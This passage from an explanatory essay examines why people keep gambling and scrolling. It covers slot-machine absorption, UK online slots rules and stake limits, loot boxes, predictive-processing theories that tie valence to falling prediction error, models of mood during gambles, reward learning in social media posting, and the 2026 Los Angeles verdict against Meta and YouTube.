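The interviews were with people who gambled heavily in one unusual city, and people who have lost a great deal may find it easier to say they didn't want to win. But laboratory studies support some of what they said. In *Measuring the slot machine zone* (2017), Murch, Chu and Clark asked people playing a real slot machine to press a button whenever shapes on panels beside it changed. People at higher risk of gambling problems more often reported feeling as if they were in a trance, and they missed more of the changes. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2018), from Dixon's laboratory, found that players reported more absorption and enjoyment on a multi-line game than on a single-line one. More absorbed players also tended to have more severe gambling problems. Neither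 study shows that absorption causes the problems, because people already in trouble may have more to escape from.

### If players don't want surprises

The zone is hard to explain with any theory in which surprise attracts people to gambling. Schüll's players wanted steady, uninterrupted play, and the habit of betting on every line makes the results less variable. A player seeking surprise should instead care about each result, welcome a jackpot and prefer a volatile machine.

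A value learner can explain the zone without appealing to surprise. Suppose an hour at the machine reliably takes someone's mind off their debts. The relief soon stops being surprising, so its prediction error falls to zero, but its learned value stays high, like that of the waiter's £8 tip in the opening section. For such a player, the real reward is quite predictable, and the random payouts mainly determine how long the money lasts. Lower volatility would make the session less likely to end early.

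People who think surprise drives gambling can reply that prediction errors can train a habit even if the player neither enjoys nor notices them. A player who says she wants to be left alone with the machine is describing what she wants from play now, which may differ from what got her started. Zack and colleagues, who treat uncertain reward as the core of gambling's addictive power, also accept that escape may be part of gambling's value for people with gambling disorder. On their view, uncertainty could create an attachment that escape could then help sustain.

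Another reply is that absorption may depend on small surprises. Someone might stop paying attention to a machine that paid 90p on every £1 spin, because they would already know the result. Zack and colleagues point out that games can combine several kinds of uncertainty, such as whether a prize will come and how big it will be. Multi-line machines make the amounts won and lost vary less, but each spin is still unpredictable.

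These replies make the theory harder to test, because prediction errors that nobody notices or wants could explain almost any behaviour. An experiment could compare an ordinary machine with one that produced the same wins and losses in a short, repeating order, at the same speed and with the same celebrations. If players became just as absorbed in the second machine once they had learned the order, absorption would not depend on surprise.

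### Britain changes the rules

Britain has changed several of these features in online slots while leaving the results random. Rules in force since October 2021 require each spin to last at least 2.5 seconds and forbid operators from celebrating a payout smaller than the stake as a win. They also ban autoplay and buttons that cut a spin short, and require games to show how much time and money the player has spent.

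The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared the six months before the changes with the six months after. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, and players didn't raise their stakes to make up for the slower spins. But the number of sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month, so the number of long sessions rose by about 6%. In surveys, the share of online slots players who said it was easy to become engrossed in the games was 82% before the changes and 83% afterwards, in March 2022.

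The comparison has no control group. Some companies had already made similar changes voluntarily, Covid restrictions were affecting where people gambled, and all the measures took effect together, so we can't tell from these figures what the ban on celebrating losses did by itself. Together, the measures may have shortened some sessions, but they probably didn't make slots much less absorbing.

The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* explains that online slots had no legal maximum stake until 2025, although machines in casinos and betting shops did. A £5 limit for all adults took effect in April 2025, followed in May by a £2 limit for 18- to 24-year-olds. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months a year earlier. The losses per spin below come from dividing figures in that report.

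| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions lasting over an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Average loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Average loss per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p |
| Total losses | About £690 million | £773 million |

Sessions became shorter and people lost slightly less in each one, but they played more sessions, and total losses rose by 12%. The comparison is less reliable because some operators had changed how they measured sessions. Counting one long session as two shorter ones would produce the same pattern in the first three rows.

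The average loss per spin rose despite the stake limit, presumably because it affected so few spins. Even in the six months after the 2021 changes, only 3.3% of spins cost more than £2 and 0.1% cost more than £10. The speed limit must also affect a minority, because an average session in early 2026 had 124 spins in 15 minutes, about one every seven seconds including any pauses. Rules like these could still help the few people who bet fastest and highest without changing the averages much.

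Online casinos have continued to grow since. *UK gambling yield reaches £4.7 billion as betting premises numbers fall* (Evans, 2026) reports that they took £1.61 billion from players between April and June 2026, up from £1.49 billion in the previous quarter. This rise doesn't show that the limits failed, because the figures cover all casino games, not just slots, and it isn't known what would have happened under the old rules. The Gambling Commission expects early findings by the end of 2026 from a fuller evaluation that includes the stake limits.

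New rules may allow a better comparison. Tupikova reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (2026) that, from that date, new machines of one major type in physical venues must have time and loss limits and show players their net position. Turbo modes and buttons that stop the reels early will be banned on these machines. Existing machines are exempt, so old and new designs could be in use at the same time. But players would choose between them, and those most attached to fast play might stay on the old ones, which could bias the comparison.

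### Loot boxes

A loot box is a package of random items inside a video game, such as costumes or weapons for a character. Many games sell loot boxes for real money, and, as with a slot machine, the player pays before finding out what the reward is. But players often can't sell the items, so there may be no return to player in money, and a rare costume has value only to the player who gets it.

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, found this in a survey of 7,422 gamers. Garea and colleagues (2021) pooled several such surveys and estimated a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem-gambling scores. The link is consistent but modest, since the two measures share only about 7% of their variation.

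The correlation could arise because loot boxes teach people to gamble, because people with gambling problems like loot boxes, or because traits such as impulsivity lead to both. In the first case, loot boxes endanger children who have never placed a bet, and in the second, game companies may be making a disproportionate share of their money from people who already have a gambling problem.

Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling. Spending on items with no random element didn't predict this, which suggests that the randomness matters. But people with a taste for random rewards might have started gambling anyway. Zendle (2019) asked 112 players of *Heroes of the Storm* about their spending before and after the game removed its loot boxes. Problem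 gamblers reported spending less afterwards, while other players reported no such fall. The study was small and relied on people's memories.

A game company could get much better evidence on whether boxes with random contents lead players to gamble by selling them to half its new players and selling the same items at fixed prices to the other half. If the players offered the boxes later gambled more, the boxes would be the likely cause.

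## The theory that falling error feels good

A value learner comes back to a machine because it has learned to value money, celebrations or relief, but this doesn't explain why any of them feels good. Predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by reducing prediction error, can't explain it by low error alone, because most people would soon be bored in a dark, quiet room where nothing happens and error stays low. Several researchers have therefore proposed that feelings depend on how error is changing rather than on how much there is. On this view, the dark room feels neutral because its error, though low, isn't falling.

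### Valence as a rate of change

Valence is how good or bad a state feels. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, gave the proposal a formula. They measure error by free energy, F, which is never smaller than the surprise of whatever someone has just sensed. Under simple assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error. Valence is the speed at which it falls:

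valence = −dF/dt

When events come in separate steps, this becomes

valence now = F a step ago − F now

If F drops from 5 to 3, valence is +2. If F then stays at 3, valence is zero, as it would be if F stayed at 300. Joffily and Coricelli compare this to a joke, which first puzzles listeners and then gives them the most pleasure when they get it.

They also distinguish emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down.

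| Error | The change is speeding up | The change is slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Hope | Happiness |
| Rising | Fear | Unhappiness |

Relief comes when error stops rising and starts to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and starts to rise.

In this theory, feelings help people learn. Rising error suggests that the world has changed, so a person should give new evidence more weight. Joffily and Coricelli tested the idea on a simulated slot machine that paid either $1 or nothing. It paid half the time for 100 plays, then switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays for the next 120, and finally repeated its first 100 results. An agent without valence settled on an estimate of 50% and did not adjust to the switches. An agent with valence and a slightly negative background mood tracked them well. The simulation shows that changes in error can help an agent learn about a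 slot machine. It does not show that they would make anyone want to play, because the agents only watched the machine and could not choose to leave it.

Later versions add expectations about the rate itself. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, suggests that people learn how fast their errors usually fall, and that intense emotions come from unexpected changes. Miller (2018), in *The Entangled Predictive Brain*, gives the example of scratching an itch. This removes an error, but the relief is so predictable that it brings little pleasure. Coming across a rare book after years of looking for it feels wonderful because the error vanishes when nobody expected it to. In simplified form,

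valence = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

A smoker on a long flight has the opposite experience. They expect a cigarette to reduce the error quickly, and every minute without one falls short of that expectation.

### Addiction as misplaced confidence

*Embodying addiction* (Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2020) uses this theory to explain why people keep taking drugs. In its account, dopamine adjusts precision, which here means a person's confidence that a course of action will lead where they expect. When an action reduces error faster than expected, confidence in it rises, and the person becomes more likely to choose it again.

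Ordinary successes soon become predictable and stop raising confidence, but a drug can keep raising it because, as in Redish's model, every dose registers as better than expected. In this theory, the user's confidence in seeking and taking the drug keeps rising, rather than the drug's learned value, and other activities become less appealing. Miller and his co-authors call the result illusory feedback, since the drug makes people feel they are coping well when they are not. They note that this can comfort someone who lives in hostile surroundings. They also argue that the harm lies in a narrowed way of life as well as in the brain.

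Miller says the account extends to gambling, but losses should bring a gambler's confidence back down, just as they lower a learned value. If gambling gives people false feedback, that feedback must come from how the machine presents its results or from what players already believe.

Arstila, Tuominen and Uusitalo (2023), in *Heads, I win*, take the second approach. They build on Schwartenbeck and colleagues' argument that people can reason well from a poor model of the world and still behave badly. On this view, recreational and problem gamblers gamble rationally given the various prior beliefs they bring to the game.

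Suppose a player believes that the 50p game pays out one time in four instead of one in six. They expect to get back 12.5p a play, so a 10p stake looks like a bargain. Suppose also they hold this belief as firmly as if they had seen 100 wins in 400 plays. If they updated it sensibly, about 600 more plays would bring their estimate down to one in five, at which they would expect only to break even. At five seconds a play, that takes 50 minutes. A mistaken belief about the odds can therefore explain a bad evening but not years of gambling, unless something keeps the player from correcting it, as might happen if they put every losing session down to bad luck.

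Some of the relevant beliefs may not concern money. Uusitalo (2022), in *The ethical implications of how problem gambling is conceptualised*, points out that gamblers give many reasons for playing, so their expected winnings can't show whether they are being rational. Someone who believes that an hour at the machine will take their mind off their troubles may be right. Uusitalo also values the account ethically because treatment depends on gamblers' ability to control their actions, and dismissing them as irrational undermines that ability. But it is easy to find a belief that would make almost any choice rational. The account becomes informative when researchers measure gamblers' beliefs first and then use them to predict who will keep playing.

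### One spin, step by step

A gambling machine creates the uncertainty that it removes every few seconds, so it may not be an ideal source of pleasure even if falling error feels good. The argument below is a deduction from Joffily and Coricelli's formula, though they don't apply it this way.

Information theory measures surprise in bits:

surprise = log₂(1 / probability)

In the 50p game, a win has a probability of one sixth and a surprise of 2.58 bits. A loss has a surprise of only 0.26 bits. The uncertainty before the result is the average of the two:

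(1/6 × 2.58) + (5/6 × 0.26) = 0.65 bits

For comparison, a coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Uncertainty can reasonably stand in for error here because predictive-processing researchers treat it as the prediction error a person expects.

| Moment | Uncertainty about the result | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the play | 0 | |
| The reel starts | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| The reel stops | 0 | +0.65 |
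| Total | | 0 |

The total doesn't depend on what happens in between. Adding up the valence of every step gives

(F₀ − F₁) + (F₁ − F₂) + … + (Fₙ₋₁ − Fₙ) = F₀ − Fₙ

Each middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. If they are equal, the total is zero, however many spins the player makes. A near-miss doesn't change this, because any extra fall in uncertainty only cancels an extra rise. If the approaching picture makes a win look like an even chance, for example, uncertainty rises from 0.65 bits to 1 before dropping to zero.

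A beginner who starts out thinking that wins and losses are equally likely can still reduce their average surprise from 1 bit to 0.65 bits by learning the true odds, but they can make this improvement only once.

Comparing the fall with an expected fall doesn't help the theory either. A regular player knows that the reel always stops and that this ends the uncertainty, so after a few hundred spins the fall should bring little excitement.

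The theory also doesn't explain why a win feels better than a loss. Either result removes all 0.65 bits of uncertainty, so both should feel equally good. If F instead stands for the surprise of each result, a win after a loss raises F from 0.26 to 2.58, giving a valence of −2.32, and the loss that usually follows gives +2.32. The win would then feel worse than any other result.

Joffily and Coricelli answer cases like this with the example of an old friend who lives far away and turns up at the door. The visit violates expectations about where the friend is, which should be unpleasant, but it fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. In their account, the brain tracks both, and the second explains the joy. A win might similarly surprise a gambler while confirming a deeper expectation of prosperity. But five plays out of six do nothing to confirm that expectation. *Learning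 to attenuate myself* (2026), a paper in the same tradition, suggests that money is rewarding because it makes people certain that they can pay their bills, but staking the rent on a slot machine makes them less certain of that.

### Four possible repairs

The theory could still hold if one of the assumptions in the zero-sum argument is wrong. Any of four changes to those assumptions would allow the theory to explain why the game attracts people, and each change leads to different predictions.

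Falls in error might count for more than rises. If falls counted double, each play would be worth (2 × 0.65) − 0.65 = 0.65. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which its author calls "very conjectural", similarly suggests that gambling can be compelling even if good and bad reward prediction errors don't add up to more than zero, because people may not combine them by ordinary addition. Without an independent reason to give falls extra weight, this explanation comes close to restating the puzzle.

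This version predicts that the most attractive game would be one the player wins half the time, with 1 bit of uncertainty per play. A game with a 1-in-100 chance of winning has only 0.08 bits, and a one-in-a-million lottery has about 0.00002. Yet in the Gambling Commission's survey, 20% of British adults had gambled in the past four weeks only by entering lottery draws. The prize obviously matters to them, but the number of bits doesn't depend on the prize. This version also predicts that tossing a coin for nothing would be more appealing than the 50p game.

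A mistaken belief in growing skill would work differently. A player who takes near-misses as progress believes they are getting better at predicting or controlling the reel. Their perceived error ends lower than it started, so the sum is positive. This fits the finding that near-misses encouraged Clark's students only when they had picked the symbol themselves. If this explanation is right, the attraction should be weakest in games with nothing to choose or time, and it should fade if a display shows players that their success rate hasn't changed in a thousand spins. The explanation does not obviously fit Schüll's most committed players, who talked about escape and certainty more than mastery.

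Perhaps the machine feels good because it resolves uncertainty faster than ordinary life does. In *Mastering uncertainty*, Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that video games raise uncertainty about success and then resolve it, and that players feel a jolt of pleasure when this happens faster than expected. They apply this account to evenly matched contests, to very difficult games with long runs of failure, and to "idle" games that present almost no challenge. In many of these games the player can improve, so some of the reduction in uncertainty lasts.

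A slot machine player can't get better at predicting the outcome, but they may be used to waiting weeks to resolve uncertainty, as with a job application. If they judge the machine by that standard, every spin resolves uncertainty surprisingly fast. Faster machines should then be more attractive, and any machine should appeal more to someone with long-running worries. The appeal should also fade with practice, as players learn what to expect from the game. But it grows in people who develop a gambling disorder, so this explanation requires their expectations to stay fixed for years.

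A variation on this idea avoids the problem. The machine may push other worries out of mind, so that a player's total error falls when they sit down and rises again when they leave. The fall and rise still cancel out over the evening, but the pleasant part comes first. After that, playing another spin feels neutral and stopping feels bad, so someone who decides one moment at a time could stay for hours without the game ever being worth it overall. Van de Cruys similarly observes that habits bring little pleasure but leave people uncomfortable when they can't carry them out. This version is the most convincing of the repairs because it matches what players say about the zone. But it gives the machine's randomness little role, and any sufficiently absorbing activity should have the same effect.

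The last possibility is excessive precision. If precision multiplies both the rise and the fall by the same amount, π, it changes nothing:

(−π × 0.65) + (π × 0.65) = 0

The spin becomes more intense without becoming more pleasant on balance. For it to be more pleasant, precision has to increase between the start of the spin and the result. If precision went from 1 to 1.5, the net pleasure of each play would be (1.5 × 0.65) − 0.65, or about 0.33. Lights and chimes might increase precision during the spin. If so, a silent, plain machine should be less attractive.

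Alternatively, the player might have too much confidence in betting itself, as in the account of drug addiction. This predicts that drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors can cause gambling problems, and some Parkinson's patients who take these drugs do develop them, but other theories of dopamine make the same prediction. A theory based on precision also has to explain why thousands of losses don't reduce the player's confidence.

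### What makes people happy during a gamble

Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people how they felt while they gambled. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), they found that happiness depended on what participants had recently expected to win and on the resulting reward prediction errors, not on how much they had earned so far. They replicated the finding with 18,420 people.

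In *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder*, a later study modelled on theirs, participants started with 500 points and made 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. After every two or three choices, they rated their happiness from 1 to 100.

The equation behind this research, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets out in full, has four parts:

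happiness = baseline + w₁ × (recent sure rewards) + w₂ × (recent expected winnings) + w₃ × (recent reward prediction errors)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each part affects a person's mood. Older events affect it less, because each new trial multiplies their effect by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1.

With an illustrative forgetting factor of one half, a player's accumulated error settles at −16.7p after a long losing run in the 50p game. A win raises it to +33.3p. A loss on the next play reduces it to +8.3p, and a second loss takes it to −4.2p. So the win keeps the accumulated error above zero for two plays. If the losses continue, it sinks back towards −16.7p, and the player's mood falls with it.

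Over a long session, the errors cancel, as they did in the opening section. This leaves only the expected result, which at a 10p stake is a loss of 1.7p a play. Rutledge's equation therefore predicts many brief lifts in mood but no lasting benefit. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) describes a similar theory, in which mood depends on the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. A lucky streak could keep someone cheerful for longer than a single win, but an unlucky streak would prolong a low mood.

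These results support the falling-error theory less than they may appear to. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (2022) notes that a reward prediction error is fundamentally different from a perceptual error because it has a sign and depends on an external reward. Successful prediction tends to go with good feelings in perception experiments, whereas in gambling tasks a large error feels good if it favours the player. The same paper cites a later experiment by Rutledge's group, in which a drug that boosted dopamine strengthened the effect of reward prediction errors on happiness.

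A defender of the theory can assume that people always expect, at some deep level, to be well off, and that any shortfall registers as error. An unexpected win then reduces that error faster than expected, and the difference between the actual and expected reduction is exactly the reward prediction error. This makes the theory fit Rutledge's data, but only because it now makes the same prediction as the rival explanation.

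Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, came closer to separating learning from reward. Participants had to learn the probability of winning, which was unrelated to the size of the reward. Their happiness followed the probability prediction error, the difference between whether they won and how likely they had thought winning was. It did not follow the error in the amount of reward, although the size of the reward did affect their choices.

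In the 50p game, the probability prediction error is +0.83 after a win and −0.17 after a loss, and would be the same if the prize were £5. This supports the idea that feelings are related to learning. It may also help explain disguised losses, if a player's brain counts any payout as a win. But these errors are still positive after wins and negative after losses, and they still average zero, so they don't show that people enjoy becoming less uncertain.

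### What people choose to learn

Ten and colleagues' experiment with cartoon monsters, described in the opening section, tests the other half of the theory. It involved real learning progress but not winnings. Participants told to learn as much as possible made more than a third of their guesses about the monster family whose tastes were random.

A person guided by a feeling of progress should have tried the random family, noticed that the feeling never came, and moved on. Learning progress did influence choices overall, which gives the theory some support. Those who stayed with the random family may have expected to make progress eventually, or felt obliged to master every family. The expectation of progress seems able to keep people at a task they cannot learn.

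These were averages over a short, harmless game, and they can't show that anyone felt compelled to continue. The experiment also recorded choices without testing whether progress felt good. Rutledge's experiments did measure feelings, but in a task where the errors concerned money. A direct test would pay people a flat fee, give them tasks on which their errors fall at different speeds, and ask them repeatedly how they feel.

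### Could any result count against it?

Joffily and Coricelli give a second example that shows the theory's flexibility. A pedestrian sees a cyclist riding dangerously and becomes increasingly sure of a collision. At one level this should feel good, because the bicycle is moving as predicted, but it feels terrible because the approaching injury violates an expectation of being safe on the street. With enough levels, one can nearly always find an expectation whose error rose or fell as needed to match the feeling. The same method could explain why gamblers enjoy winning, why they prefer the zone to winning, and why most people stop after a few pounds.

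Joffily and Coricelli answer that a test must assume a particular model of what the person expects, and they regard the theory's flexibility as a strength. That is fair if researchers choose the model before collecting the ratings. They admit it isn't yet clear which levels matter most for feelings, but they guess that surprise belongs mainly to the lower levels and valence to the higher ones.

The theory's proponents suggest two tests. Researchers could estimate a person's prediction errors from brain recordings or a fitted model, calculate how fast the errors are changing, and compare that rate with how the person reports feeling. They could also change people's moods before a task in which the odds keep shifting. According to the theory, people learn such tasks best at a particular, slightly low mood, so cheering them up should help those below that level and hinder those above it.

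A slot machine game with no prizes would allow a simpler test. Players could rate their feelings just before a spin, while the reels turn, and after the result. If rising uncertainty feels bad and falling uncertainty feels good, players should feel worst during the wait and relieved at the result. If they enjoyed the wait most, the simplest version of the theory would be wrong.

Another experiment could separate the effect of falling error from that of reward. The machine would pay 50p on one play in six, as before, but in a hidden order that players could gradually learn but not use to win more. As they learned, they would predict their losses better. If the falling-error theory is right, they should feel better during this learning, even though they are losing money at the same rate. Rutledge's equation predicts no such improvement, on average. A defender of the theory who thinks that the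 expectation of being well off matters more would have to say so before the experiment began.

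## Social media feeds and the 2026 jury trials

A social media feed is a stream of posts that an app chooses for each user, offering jokes, news, messages and approval instead of money. People often compare it to a slot machine because users don't know whether the next post will be any good. In March 2026 lawyers in Los Angeles argued that features of Instagram and YouTube made them a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jury found against Meta and Google. There is good evidence that people respond to online rewards and that many use these apps more than they want to, but much less evidence that unpredictability is the reason.

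### How a feed delivers rewards

The app typically predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or share each post it could show, and ranks the most promising first. If the user lingers over a video about sourdough, the app raises its estimate for baking videos, and if they swipe past, it lowers the estimate. The app therefore learns from its own prediction errors about the user's behaviour.

Older websites divided their content into pages, so readers had to decide at the end of each page whether to click for more. Infinite scroll removes that decision by loading more posts before the user reaches the bottom. Swiping through the feed resembles a variable-ratio schedule, because good posts appear unpredictably and faster swiping brings the next one sooner.

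Pull-to-refresh is the phone gesture most like pulling a slot machine's lever. The user drags the top of the feed down, lets go and waits a moment to see whether anything new appears. But someone waiting for friends to like a photo can't hurry them by pulling more often, so the schedule is closer to a variable-interval schedule, on which pigeons peck steadily at a moderate rate. If the app has an endless supply of posts from strangers, every pull brings something new, and the schedule is more like a slot machine's ratio schedule.

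Notifications are cues that a reward may be waiting. In principle they could reduce checking, since someone whose phone always buzzes for a message from their sister doesn't need to keep looking for one. But the buzz is a less reliable cue if the phone also buzzes for trivial updates. And when a notification is vague, such as "Somebody commented on your photo," the user can learn the details only by opening the app.

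Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons had to peck for their food, but a viewer on autoplay gets the next reward without doing anything.

Infinite scroll and autoplay would make stopping harder even if every post were equally good, so a feed could keep people using it for hours without exploiting unpredictability.

### Odds that learn from the player

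Unlike a slot machine's odds of paying out, a feed's odds of showing something enjoyable depend on who is using it and what they did before. Suppose someone enjoys 40% of football videos and 10% of cooking videos. If a new feed shows them equal numbers of each, they will enjoy 25% of what they see. Once the app has learned to show football nine times out of ten, they will enjoy 37%.

The table gives the typical prediction error for a user who knows the odds, with an enjoyable post scored as 1 and any other as 0. The last two rows are for a hypothetical app that also learns which football videos the user likes.

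| Feed | Posts the user enjoys | Typical error per post |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 25% | 0.43 |
| Nine in ten are football | 37% | 0.48 |
| Mostly the right football videos | 80% | 0.40 |
| Only the right football videos | 100% | 0 |

A value learner should prefer feeds with a higher share of good posts. An error-seeker should start losing interest once more than half the posts are good, and should abandon a feed where every post is good. If unpredictability keeps people scrolling, an app could hold their attention longer by mixing in some bad posts. A ranking system trained to increase time on the app would tend towards that mix even if nobody planned it. A company could check its own records to see whether this has happened.

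A feed can also be worth the time people spend on it, whereas a slot machine loses players money on average. If ten minutes of videos is the most enjoyable thing available on a bus, an unbiased learner should watch them. The feed leaves the user worse off when they give up something better, such as sleep. That loss can be harder to notice than a gambler's, because the screen doesn't show lost sleep the way a slot machine shows a falling balance.

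### What likes do to posting

Most research that applies learning models to social media concerns posting, because each post has a recorded time and number of likes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They modelled how long people waited before posting again, treating posts like an animal's lever presses and likes like the food it receives.

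In their model, posting again quickly takes more effort, while waiting delays the next batch of likes. The following simplified formula shows the trade-off. It uses τ for the number of days between posts, R for average likes per day and C for the effort that posting takes:

cost = C/τ + R × τ

The cost is lowest when τ is the square root of C/R. If C is 80, someone who averages 20 likes a day should post every two days, and someone who averages 80 should post daily. A 1% rise in the reward rate should shorten the wait between posts by about 0.5%. Lindström and colleagues estimated reductions of 0.34% on Instagram and between 0.18% and 0.41% on the forums, which are smaller than predicted but in the right direction.

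On Instagram, people waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate. The researchers also sorted users from all four sites into four groups, one of which hardly responded to likes.

These records alone can't show that likes cause posting. Someone on holiday might post more often and also get more likes because their pictures are better. The researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

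This experiment shows an effect of average reward, not of unpredictability. The average number of likes rose from 4.5 to 14.5, but the standard deviation was 2.9 in both halves. Relative to the average, likes were less predictable in the half where people posted more slowly. To test unpredictability, the researchers could have given one group exactly 10 likes per post and another group anything from 0 to 20. Only the average matters in the formula above, so both groups should post equally often. If the second group posted more, that would support the comparison with gambling.

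In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted seven models to the posting histories of 2,696 Twitter users. They didn't test unpredictability either. The best models combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace whatever the response, and fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People posted again sooner after getting more likes than they had been getting, but the effect was small. The typical user averaged only about one like per post, so many people had little reward to learn from. More frequent posters relied more on habit.

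Turner and colleagues also looked for a bias that could make a losing game attractive, the tendency to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. A model with the bias performed better in their first sample of 1,138 people, but a model without it performed better in the second sample of 1,558. They concluded that there was little evidence for the bias. When they used a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, more frequent posters reacted less to disappointing numbers of likes, but the correlation was only about 0.07.

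None of the model's measures of learning or habit was related to users' wellbeing. This is weak reassurance, because the questionnaire captured happiness better than distress. The study also provides no evidence about people who scroll for hours and never post. Turner and colleagues suggest that researchers could adapt the model to scrolling, with the feed's content as the reward.

### More use than people want

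Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Instagram's owner, Meta, was asked in the Los Angeles trial about documents on keeping young users. If people weren't having a good experience, he replied, "why would they keep using the product?" His argument depends on users learning, without bias, how much the product is worth to them. Gamblers who keep playing despite serious harm are one reason to doubt this assumption, and an experiment on phone use provides another.

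*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 study of how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid some participants to cut their use for three weeks. These participants continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using them now makes people use them more later.

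Other participants were offered a tool for setting daily limits on their own app use. Without being paid to, 89% of them set limits, which people who always did what they planned would not need. On average, those offered the tool used the apps less than the control group did. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. That implies total use of about two hours and 35 minutes a day. The estimate for self-control problems was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%.

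So the answer to Zuckerberg's question is that people can keep using a product beyond the point they would choose in advance. But the experiment doesn't identify what draws them back, because the researchers paid people and gave them limits without changing the content of the feeds. They compare social media with cigarettes, alcohol and sugary drinks. Cola tastes the same every time, so people can evidently consume too much of something that doesn't surprise them.

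### Predictive accounts of the attention economy

The essay *Social Media Platforms* (2022), by philosophers who work on predictive processing, applies the theory that a fall in prediction error feels good. It proposes that features of these platforms all offer a quick and easy expected reduction in error, and that the pleasant feelings this produces attract people.

As with a spin of a slot machine, though, opening a vague notification only removes the uncertainty that the notification created. A feed can do better than a slot machine when a post teaches the user something, because that reduction in error lasts, but useful posts are not what worries people about feeds.

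White, Clark and Miller (2024), in *Digital Being*, focus instead on what people learn from a feed. In predictive processing, a person's predictions come from a generative model, an internal model of how the world works. To live well, people need this model to be accurate and to adapt as circumstances change. White and colleagues argue that some social media platforms distort the model and stop it from adapting.

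For example, a teenager who mostly sees filtered faces might come to expect one in the mirror, and seeing their own face would then produce a prediction error. Applying a filter and collecting likes would reduce the error for a while without correcting the expectation. On this account, the feed can do harm even if its rewards are regular. White and colleagues use the same framework to explain why some digital products don't have these effects.

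The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg's *Adversarial inference* (2023) starts from the observation that people feel sudden urges to check their phones when nothing on the phone has changed. Information overload can't explain these urges, because no new information has arrived. Some algorithms build models of users to keep them scrolling, but Bruineberg puts more emphasis on how easily the apps provide unlimited novelty, anywhere and at any time, with only tiny movements.

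Ordinary value learning leads to a similar conclusion. If checking takes two seconds, even a small chance of an interesting message makes it worthwhile. The problem is the 20 minutes of scrolling that can follow. If checking is worthwhile because it is so quick, leaving the phone in another room should reduce it, even though the rewards remain just as unpredictable. That prediction separates Bruineberg's view from a simple gambling account, in which the uncertainty itself is the attraction.

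These accounts are hypotheses about mechanisms, and the studies of posting and self-control weren't designed to choose between them.

### The case of K.G.M.

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the verdict. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, constantly compared herself with others and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. At school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

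Section 230, an American law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers sued over the design of the apps. In their "digital casino" argument, they cited infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. One of the lawyers, Mark Lanier, called this "the engineering of addiction". According to an internal Meta memo shown to the jury, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps.

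The casino comparison fits some of these features better than others. Notifications and likes are rewards, or signals of rewards, that arrive irregularly. Infinite scroll and autoplay resemble modern slot machines' uninterrupted play, which players seem to value for its steadiness. Beauty filters fit the comparison less well because they involve no chance.

Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, replied that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes. They cited medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor in her problems. Snapchat and TikTok were also defendants but settled before the trial.

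On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the total, $4.2 million, to Meta and the remaining $1.8 million to YouTube. The suit accused the companies of failing to warn about the risks of using their platforms, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

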